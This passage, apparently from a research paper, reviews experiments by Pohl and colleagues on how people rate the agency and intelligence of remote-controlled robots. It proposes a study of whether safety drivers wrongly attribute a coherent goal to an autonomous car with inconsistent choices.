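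Pohl and colleagues come closest to testing how people react to a robot with no consistent aim. They filmed small box-shaped robots on wheels and called them only "entities" to avoid suggesting a mind. In one experiment, 80 people watched five videos of a robot that always stopped in the narrow space between two neighbouring boxes, and five of a robot that stopped beside other boxes in no particular pattern. The participants rated the consistent robot higher on agency, on the capacity for experience and on one of two measures of intelligence.

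The researchers had meant that consistency to suggest only that the robot could reach the same end in different ways, but participants also rated the robot as better at learning from experience, more efficient and more sensitive to its surroundings. In another experiment, one robot pushed a box along, while the other stopped as soon as it hit the box. People rated the one that stopped as more intelligent and more aware of its context, although both had driven into the box. A person steered the robots by remote control throughout, so these ratings do not reflect anything about the robots' own policies.

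People would probably see the two-merge car as consistent, since it does the same thing every time it reaches the same merge. They might therefore think it has a purpose and good judgement in general, even though no sensible trade-off fits its choices. Pohl and colleagues' results make this plausible but do not establish it, because participants gave ratings and were not asked to identify the robot's goal or predict its next move.

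A direct test would show some people the two-merge car and others a car that optimises fixed weights. Both groups would describe what their car was trying to do, and could answer "nothing consistent". They would then predict how it would behave in new merges and decide when to take over. If people named a goal for the two-merge car as often as for the other car, and then failed to brake where that goal led them to expect safe behaviour, the habit of attributing goals would be a hazard for safety drivers.
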